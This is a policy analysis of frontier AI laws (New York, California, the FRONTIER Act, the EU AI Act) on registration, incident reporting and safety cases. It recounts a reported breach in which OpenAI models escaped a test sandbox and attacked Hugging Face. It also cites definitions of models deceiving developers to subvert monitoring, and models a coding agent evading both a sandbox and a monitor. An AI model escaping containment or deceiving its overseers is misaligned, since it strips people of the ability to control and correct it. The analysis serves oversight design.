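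One of their reasons is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers have found ways to improve a model after the main training run, and can also let it compute for longer when answering. A threshold based on training alone may therefore miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. A spending test also spares universities and small startups, which might cross a computation threshold as hardware becomes cheaper.

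They also argued that many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole. If a laboratory has weak security, a thief could steal research secrets that don't belong to any one model. If employees give AI systems too much freedom inside the company, the danger may come from several models working together. Rules that apply to one model at a time are poorly suited to such problems.

The US texts adopt only part of this approach, because a developer's revenue or spending matters only if it has trained a frontier model or started to. A company that spent $3 billion on twenty general-purpose models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would not have to register in New York or under the FRONTIER Act, since no model passes 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could cover it. In the EU, the company would have to file twenty notifications if it meant to sell all the models there.

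These are fairly good arguments for using a company's characteristics to decide who has to file, but much weaker arguments about what the company should have to report. A law could apply only to companies that spend more than a billion dollars on AI and still require each to file a short notice before every large training run. The notice might give the start date, the planned computation, the expected end date and the location of the computers.

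Such notices would let officials do several things that they cannot do with a list of companies or a disclosure statement giving a laboratory's address and shareholders. They could schedule government testers for when the model is ready, instead of learning about it from the launch announcement. If a laboratory reported that a model had tried to escape its controls, they could check whether the laboratory was training a much larger successor. They could also compare the notices with other evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use, and ask about any unreported run.

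A list of planned runs would be very valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, so the office would need much better security than a company register has. Developers also change their plans, so the law would have to specify when delaying or enlarging a run requires a new notice. It can also be hard to define a single run, because developers often continue training an existing model in stages. The US definitions partly address this by counting computation from later fine-tuning toward the original run's total. These problems seem manageable if the law covers only a few large companies and a few of their largest runs. The early warning seems worth the trouble for those runs, but it wouldn't be for small experiments.

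### One run under the three rules

Suppose a developer plans a model with 10^12 parameters and will train it on 5 × 10^13 tokens. A common approximation is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Roughly two of these go into computing the model's output, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations.

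This is thirty times the EU threshold and three times the US one. (The formula assumes that every parameter is at work on every token. If only a tenth of them are active at a time, as in some modern designs, the run takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but would not have a frontier model in New York.)

If the run lasts 90 days at a constant rate, it uses about 3.3 × 10^24 operations a day. It reaches 10^25 at the end of day 3 and 10^26 at the end of day 30.

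Now suppose that the developer settled the plan and reserved the computers on February 10, and that the run begins on March 1. Some of the work takes place in New York, and the developer intends to sell the model in the EU. It has never trained a frontier model before, but it is above the New York and federal money thresholds. To compare the rules, suppose also that the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced more than a year ago and that New York's registration rule still applies.

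| Date | Operations so far | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | 0 | Notification to the European Commission, two weeks after the plan became firm |
| March 1 (day 1) | 0 | Disclosure statement and payment to DIGIT before training starts |
| March 3 (day 3) | 10^25 | Nothing new, if it has notified the Commission |
| March 30 (day 30) | 10^26 | No new registration filing |
| May 29 (day 90) | 3 × 10^26 | No new registration filing; the run ends |
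| May 30 or late June | 3 × 10^26 | Disclosure statement and fee to the Under Secretary |

The Commission would hear about the run five days before it started. Even if the developer had not foreseen how much computation the run would use, its two weeks to notify the Commission would start on March 3 and end on March 17, when the run would be less than a fifth complete.

According to National Law Review's summary, a company becomes a frontier developer under New York law when it begins training with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations. It therefore needs its statement on file from the first day of training. If it did all the work in other states, the duty would begin only when it deployed or operated the model partly in New York.

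The federal date is uncertain because the bill covers a developer that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" but doesn't mention intention. On one reading, the developer qualifies on March 1, when it starts to train what will become a frontier model, and the 90 days end on May 30, one day after the run ends. On a more literal reading, there is no frontier model until the computation passes 10^26 at the end of March, so the developer has until late June. Congress could settle this by adopting New York's reference to intended computation.

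So a newly covered developer could finish this run inside the FRONTIER Act's grace period on either reading. On the literal reading, it could also sell the model for about a month before registering, although it would still have to publish a transparency report at launch. But a run at half the speed would still be going at the deadline, and the fine-tuning that follows most large runs might be too. The developer would have to register before continuing either one.

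A three-month wait for the disclosure statement would do little harm by itself, since the statement contains nothing about the training run. The bigger problem is that the bill gives a newly covered developer the same 90 days to publish its frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A company could therefore train its first frontier model from start to finish before it had to publish any plan for handling those risks.

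An established developer would have no grace period, because it would already be on both registers. It would not need to change its disclosure statements if it completed the same run, or even one ten times larger. The first US filing to reflect the new model might be the quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, which both New York law and the federal bill require. Under DIGIT's current guidance, the summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If employees began using the model in June, DIGIT would receive the summary by July 30, about five months after the run began.

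## Who must report an incident, and what does the office do with the report?

The office receives summaries every quarter, but developers must report serious incidents sooner, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The duty applies to every frontier developer, including startups that earn far less than $500 million a year, although New York fines only large developers for failing to report. The FRONTIER Act would extend it nationwide, and the EU has a similar rule for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The laws differ most in what they count as an incident. This probably matters more than the deadline, because developers don't have to report an event that doesn't qualify.

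### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's legislators copied its definition word for word. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
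- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

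Under these definitions, if a thief copied an entire frontier model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Nor would a developer have to report that it lost control of a model if it contained the model before anyone was injured. Only the fourth event can qualify without any harm, and it requires deception.

The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition from the first and third events and keeps the other two almost unchanged. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or "loss of control of such model", even if nobody was injured. This wider definition would cover near misses. It would also bring in some trivial reports, because the bill doesn't define loss of control. One developer might report every agent that ignored an instruction, while another might argue that it never loses control of a model it can still switch off.

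The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the property damage can be far below $1 billion. But some harm must have occurred, so the definition excludes most near misses.

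### Deadlines and contents

The EU's statutory deadline is vague. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. Developers that have signed the code's safety chapter have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

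| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | learns facts that support a reasonable belief | becomes aware of its model's involvement (under the code) |
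| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short plain statement, whether internal use was involved | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, whether internal use was involved, anything added by regulation | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the code also asks for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same as California | Tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours | No separate rule |

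When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers find logs on June 1 that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and finish investigating on June 22. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would run out on June 4. In California, the developer could argue that it only discovered the incident on June 22, and report on July 7. New York's two starting points leave a little room for the same argument, but the more natural reading is that the earlier one counts.

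The FRONTIER Act's deadline was longer, at 15 days, in the discussion draft its sponsors released in June 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

A developer that has 72 hours to report will often not know what caused the incident, so the first report may be mostly guesswork. This is fine if the developer updates the office later, but in California and New York a developer "may" amend its report and has no duty to do so. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. New York could move closer to the EU's approach without a new statute, because section 1429 lets DIGIT consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". The Under Secretary could also add questions by regulation.

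The 24-hour rule is narrower than it looks. In all three US texts, it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already meet the definition. Imagine that a developer loses control of a model that is now interfering with a hospital's equipment, but nobody has been hurt yet and the model hasn't deceived anyone. In California and New York this isn't a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply, even though this is the kind of emergency it seems to be for. (Any sensible developer would call the police anyway.)

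The urgent warning also goes to whichever authority suits the emergency. This doesn't have to be the filing office, which can't evacuate a building. The FRONTIER Act may have a gap here. It requires a report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. Read literally, this means a developer that has warned the police about the most dangerous kind of incident doesn't have to report it to the Under Secretary at all. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this, and Congress could fix it by changing a few words.

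### Two rival federal bills

Two other bills in Congress would create their own incident reporting requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require "certain artificial intelligence model developers" to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026. Commerce would choose which models the bill covers and would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

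The bill would give a developer seven days from discovering an incident to report it. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the developer would then have to send updates as it learned more, which California and New York do not require. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence. The reports would be protected from public disclosure, but the Secretary could use them to respond to risks and enforce the law.

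The bill covers safety incidents, dangerous capabilities and security breaches, according to Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office (*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). The examples that PYMNTS relays from Reuters include models that try to evade human oversight, so an attempt could be reportable even if it failed.

If Commerce chooses which models are covered, officials could add a small model that turned out to be dangerous, which a fixed compute threshold would miss. But no developer would have to report anything until Commerce had designated some models, and a reluctant department could delay or designate very few.

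Moran also co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. That bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would allow the department to order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". If Congress passed all three bills unchanged, one incident could require reports to two departments on three deadlines.

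### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The incident is a good test of the definitions because it was obviously serious but nobody was reported hurt.

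Even if the models were above the compute threshold, the first and third events would not meet the definition that California and New York share, because no one was killed or injured. The second would meet it only if the breach caused harm on a catastrophic scale, and no such harm is known.

The fourth event is harder to rule out. OpenAI could point out that the breach began in a test, but the exception only covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A test of whether a model can hack a target isn't obviously a test of whether it will deceive its own developer. So the exception may not apply, but somebody would still have to show that the models used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Finding a hole in a sandbox is not necessarily deceptive. It therefore seems quite possible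 that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to California. (New York's law was not yet in force.)

Under the FRONTIER Act, the breach would very probably have been reportable as a loss of control. The Act does not exempt tests from that category or require an injury. OpenAI could argue that it could have stopped the models at any time, but that argument is weak because the models were already inside another company's systems.

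The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. Moran's earlier bill seems to fit better because its examples include evading oversight, but it would apply only if Commerce had designated the models. In the EU, the breach could count as a serious incident if it seriously harmed property or infringed people's data rights. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a model that its developer has not yet put on the market.

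A reporting deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on July 23, but OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21. A reporting deadline can't shorten the week it took OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the attack on July 16.

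### The Medicare portal

In another case that summer, OpenAI took longer to tell the government concerned. It learned in August 2026 of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later.

Under a 72-hour limit, the report would have been due by September 3 at the latest, so the government would have heard at least a week earlier, and perhaps more than five weeks earlier. Moran's seven-day limit would have brought the report forward by at least three days. California's 15-day limit might have changed nothing, since a developer that learned of the incident on August 26 or later could still have reported on time on September 10.

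But none of the US rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A developer reports to the office named in the statute, and that office decides whether to tell anyone else. California's list of permitted recipients includes the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but no foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include a foreign ministry. The access would also have to count as an incident, which it wouldn't in either state without an injury or deception. If one of OpenAI's models got into the portal on its own, that might count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. A reporting law of its own would be much more reliable for Australia than depending on New York officials to forward a report.

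### What the office does with a report

In California, developers and members of the public file reports through the same online portal, which is in the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under section 22757.13, as CounselStack reproduces it, Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. New York and the FRONTIER Act have the same rule.

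An office that left developers' reports unread would be breaking its legal duty to review them, and in principle a court could order it to read them. But none of the three texts sets a deadline for the review or requires a written conclusion, a reply to the developer or an investigation. An official who read a report quickly, found it worrying and took no action would still have complied.

It's also hard to see who would enforce even this modest duty. A developer has little reason to sue the office for not reading its incident reports, and the public can't see the reports, so it won't know which ones are unread.

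The reviewer may want more information than the developer's report contains. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws give the state offices no express power to demand logs or interview staff. In New York, a large developer must name a contact to receive DIGIT's inquiries, but the section does not expressly require the contact to answer them. The FRONTIER Act would go further for very large developers by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment by an independent verification organization after an incident. The AI Office can require a provider to supply documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which puts it on step 4 of the ladder, while the state offices are on step 3.

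It is understandable that the office doesn't have to review public reports, because an open web form attracts spam and complaints about rude chatbots, but this means it could miss a serious report from a victim. The Hugging Face breach shows that a victim can notice an attack before the developer does, and victims report through the public channel. A better rule might require the office to review any report from an organisation that says an AI system has attacked it.

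#### Passing the report on

Both states let officials decide whether to share a report, but they differ in what officials must consider. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may share a report, and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when doing so. In New York, the office "may" consider those risks but is not required to. It "shall consider" sending reports to the state Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits, though it meets that duty even if it considers sending a report and decides against it.

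The federal bills leave less to the official's discretion. With the FRONTIER Act's opt-in, state attorneys general would not have to persuade anyone that a particular report is important. Under Moran's bill, Commerce would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees, although it would presumably decide which ones qualify. Rules like these help prevent an office from keeping an embarrassing report to itself.

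#### Secrecy and the yearly report

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. In New York, the exemption also covers copies the office sends to other government bodies.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about whether incident reports would stay confidential. Developers would submit them "confidentially", and only staff with a specific need to know could see them. But the bill's Freedom of Information Act exemption, in section 5, covers only material that independent verification organizations and the developers they assess submit under that section. It does not mention incident reports, which come under section 4. The general exemption for confidential commercial information would probably protect much of their content, but officials might have to defend withholding it in court. Copies held by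 state attorneys general would raise the same question under each state's records law. A developer that expects its report to become public will write as little as possible, so the sponsors should extend the exemption to incident reports.

The public gets an anonymised, aggregated summary once a year. California's office must produce these summaries from January 1, 2027, and New York's from January 1, 2028. The first federal report under the FRONTIER Act is also due by January 1, 2028. The state reports go to legislators and the governor, and New York's must include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

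These summaries may contain very little. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even a brief description of an incident could identify the developer, and a cautious office might publish only the number of incidents. That number would be hard to interpret, since zero could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the narrow definition or that nobody filed a report. The summaries also only have to cover incidents that the office has reviewed, so they can leave out a report from the public that nobody opened.

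### When a federal report is enough

A developer could have to report the same incident to several governments, and both states have a way to reduce the duplication. The office may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute. The federal rule's reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. To use the substitute, a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule then violates state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets these conditions.

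New York also requires a developer that takes this route to send the office a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. California has no such rule, so its office could designate a federal standard and then stop hearing about incidents unless the federal government shared them.

Deciding what counts as equivalent takes judgement. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so California might accept the bill as equivalent, while New York would probably have to refuse it. A law with the FRONTIER Act's definition and deadline ought to satisfy both states. New York would also gain copies of reports on thefts of weights and losses of control that hurt nobody, which developers don't have to report under the state's own definition.

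This matters only if the states keep their reporting laws, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override. On November 19, 2026, Trahan's office published a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast found a week later that no bill text had followed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that her co-sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Any bill reintroduced in January will go to a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes.

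### Can an office without investigators learn enough?

One criticism of these offices is that they learn only what developers tell them. A developer decides whether an event meets the definition, writes the account and chooses whether to update it. If the developer concludes that its model wasn't being deceptive, the office may never hear of the event or have a chance to disagree. New York's budget for its act could pay for some capable investigators, but the reporting section gives them no right to inspect anything.

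The main reply comes from aviation, where a reporting system with no investigators of its own has done much good. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

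The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System around 100,000 reports a year. Analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove anything that could identify the person. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

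People report partly because it protects them. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot can also avoid a penalty for a violation that the FAA learns of some other way, but only if it was unintentional, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

Aviation's confidential reporting system can do without investigators because another agency has them, so it doesn't show that AI offices can do without them too. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and its staff can examine the wreckage, take the flight recorders and question the crew. The confidential system handles the much larger number of events that don't involve a crash. The California and New York laws cover roughly the AI equivalents of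 events that would go to the Safety Board, but they provide no comparable investigators and no protected channel for reporting near misses.

Aviation analysts also receive 100,000 reports a year from people who have no reason to coordinate their stories, so they can spot a confusing procedure even if many reporters leave things out. An AI office might receive three a year, each cleared by a company's lawyers, which is too few for one report to supply what another leaves out. The closest equivalent to the pilots would be the thousands of people who work at AI companies. California's law already provides for reports from covered employees, which the Attorney General summarises every year. But these are whistleblower complaints, and an engineer who wants to describe her own mistake needs a different kind of protection.

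*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries on seven dimensions, including who sends and receives reports, how far a risk must have materialised before it is reportable, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report arrives. It also discusses the difference between agencies that regulate an industry, as the FAA does, and agencies that don't, such as NASA. California is better placed than New York in this respect, because an emergency services office has less power over developers than a financial regulator does. Both states do poorly on follow-up, because so little has to happen after a report arrives.

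*A Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems* (Ortega, 2025) would give the government a much larger role. Ortega compares frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Under his plan, a developer would prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and report any later incidents to a government agency. The agency would then help change the developer's safety and security procedures in response. This is close to step 5 of the ladder, and it needs officials who understand the systems well enough to improve on what the developer's own engineers suggest. State government probably has few such people.

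A smaller change would deal with much of the criticism. A legislature could let the office ask written questions about any incident, require truthful answers within a week or so, and let it bring in outside experts for the few serious cases. The legislature could also require developers to report losses of control and thefts of weights whether or not anyone is hurt, and promise not to penalise them for honest mistakes they report promptly. Developers might still hide the worst incidents, but this would be harder if the office could put the same questions to the victim, as it could have done with Hugging Face.

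## Can a safety case simply be filed, or must someone judge it?

Operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants were writing safety cases long before anyone trained a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to the context in which the system will be deployed. The context matters because the same model might be safe enough to answer the public's questions but not to run unattended on its developer's own servers. A filing office could easily accept such a document, but that would establish only that the developer has an argument, not whether the argument is any good.

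### How a safety case is built

A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument and assumptions. The claim is that something is safe enough for a particular use and length of time. The evidence is what the developer has measured or observed, such as test results. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that are easier to test. The assumptions are what the developer takes to be true without having shown it.

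*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that advanced AI is safe into four categories. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. If AI becomes much more powerful, the developer might instead defer to the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible. Inability is the simplest to argue, but it becomes harder to claim as models improve.

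Suppose a developer wants its newest model to work as a coding agent on the company's own network for three months, during which engineers will give it about a million tasks. The main worry is that it might break into systems outside the company. A very short safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over three months and a million tasks, the model is very unlikely to reach an outside system without anyone noticing |
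| Argument | The model rarely tries to get out; the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) stops nearly all attempts; a monitor catches nearly all the attempts that the sandbox doesn't stop |
| Evidence | The model made no attempt in 3,000 realistic test tasks; when testers told it to try, it got out of the sandbox in 1 of 100 attempts; the monitor flagged 96 of 100 staged escapes |
| Assumptions | The model behaves the same way in tests and in real work; the sandbox and the monitor fail independently; nobody changes the model or the network |

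This looks reassuring, but the argument doesn't hold up. Seeing no attempts in 3,000 tasks doesn't show that the model never tries. By a common rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Here that is one in 1,000, so the model might try to get out 1,000 times in a million tasks. If the sandbox lets through 1% of attempts and the monitor misses 4% of those, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is

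1,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.4.

That gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one unnoticed escape, which is hard to call "very unlikely". The true rate of attempts may be far lower, but the developer hasn't shown that it is. The developer would need forty times as many clean tests, or 120,000, to bring the expected number down to 0.01 with the same sandbox and monitor.

The multiplication also requires the sandbox and the monitor to fail independently. A model clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If every attempt that gets past the sandbox also gets past the monitor, the expected number of unnoticed escapes rises from 0.4 to 10.

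A registrar doing a completeness check would accept this filing, because it has all four parts and every number is accurate. To reject it, an official has to notice that 3,000 tests are too few and that the independence assumption is doubtful for this model. She also has to decide what probability is low enough, which depends partly on how much risk the public should bear.

Legislators could turn some of this into rules that a clerk can apply. For example, they could require the filing office to reject any filing that reports fewer than 100,000 test tasks. But the developer would still choose the tasks, and someone would have to look at them, because 100,000 easy tasks might reveal less than 1,000 hard ones.

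### How British regulators handle safety cases

In July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift restarted the pump without knowing the valve was missing, and the resulting explosion and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Under the regulations that followed, an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case.

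The regulator accepts a safety case only if its specialists judge that the operator has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and has adequate means of controlling them. This puts the offshore regime on step 6 of the ladder. The operator remains responsible for safety after the regulator accepts its case.

Under the British rules for chemical plants, large fuel depots and other major-hazard sites on land, operators of the most hazardous sites must send the authorities a safety report. Officials examine the report and then tell the operator their conclusions. An existing site can keep running in the meantime, but if officials find that its measures for preventing or limiting a major accident are seriously deficient, they must prohibit it from operating. These rules are therefore at step 5, with a duty to act in the worst cases.

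Both regimes need regulators who can tell a sound argument from a weak one, and a case that looks complete can be very weak. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up most of the aircraft type's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

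The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and concluded in The Nimrod Review (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly.

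Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed calling them "risk cases", to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. His findings are evidence against filing safety cases unread, but they also suggest that adding a reviewer is not enough, because the Nimrod case had a reviewer who expected to approve it.

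### What AI law makes developers file

New York and the FRONTIER Act both rely mainly on frontier AI frameworks. Section 1421 in the New York State Senate's text requires a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year) to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten matters. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages a model that might get around oversight inside the company.

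The FRONTIER Act has a similar list of nine matters for its large frontier developers, which have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The U.S. House text also directs the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These requirements could raise the standard of frameworks considerably, depending on how the Under Secretary writes them.

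A framework describes how a developer will decide whether its models are safe, whereas a safety case is an argument that a particular model is safe for a particular use. In the coding-agent example, the framework might commit the developer to testing for escape attempts before using a model internally. It would not contain the results or the reasons why 3,000 clean tests are enough.

Some developers write one framework for several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers frontier models under California's law and models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

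Neither US text generally requires developers to send their frameworks to the filing office; they only have to publish them. New York's section 1429 lets DIGIT consider requiring developers to send theirs. Under the federal bill, a developer that redacts its published framework must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but she would have to get the other frameworks from the developers' websites.

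Of the US filings, the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use come closest to covering the coding agent before its release, though a developer can agree on a different schedule with the office. They fall short of a safety case because a developer can report that it assessed the risk and found it low without including its argument or evidence.

The Under Secretary's duty to review developers' reports appears to include the summaries, but New York's review duty covers only incident reports. DIGIT could therefore leave the quarterly summaries unread without breaking New York's rule, which puts those summaries on step 1 of the ladder.

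A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and any involvement of outside evaluators, but it does not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The EU's code of practice requires considerably more of developers that have signed its safety chapter. They must send the AI Office a framework and, by the time they put a model on the EU market, a model report. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margins the developer has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and document the developer's evaluations and safeguards.

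| Document | Is it about a particular model? | Must it argue that the risk is acceptable? | Is it a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in New York, the FRONTIER Act or the EU code | No | No | No |
| Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Not necessarily | No | No |
| US transparency report | Yes | No | No |
| EU model report | Yes | Yes | Nearly |

The EU model report has a claim, an argument, evidence and something close to a list of assumptions. Its main shortcoming is that the first report isn't due until the developer places the model on the market, so a developer could train a model and use it internally for months before having to justify the risk to anyone in government.

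### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes applying safety cases much earlier. It states that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

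OpenAI's guidelines cover how it trains a model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, reports that a team that wants to start or continue a run writes the safety case. A colleague outside the team then writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must begin the procedure for pausing every affected run.

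Legislators could borrow the dissent report by requiring developers to file one with every safety case, along with the team's reply. An official who isn't an expert on sandboxes would then at least have a list of the weakest points. In the coding-agent example, a competent colleague would probably have questioned whether the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. An official checking only for completeness could confirm that the team had answered each objection, but not that the answers were convincing.

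The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list that would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice if fully followed. But he did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Any such list covers only the failures somebody thought of. Anyone making a safety case has to argue that the safeguards together are enough, which is harder than showing that each one exists.

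By November, OpenAI was using safety cases internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These are real approvals, but the people who give them work for OpenAI or sit on its foundation's board.

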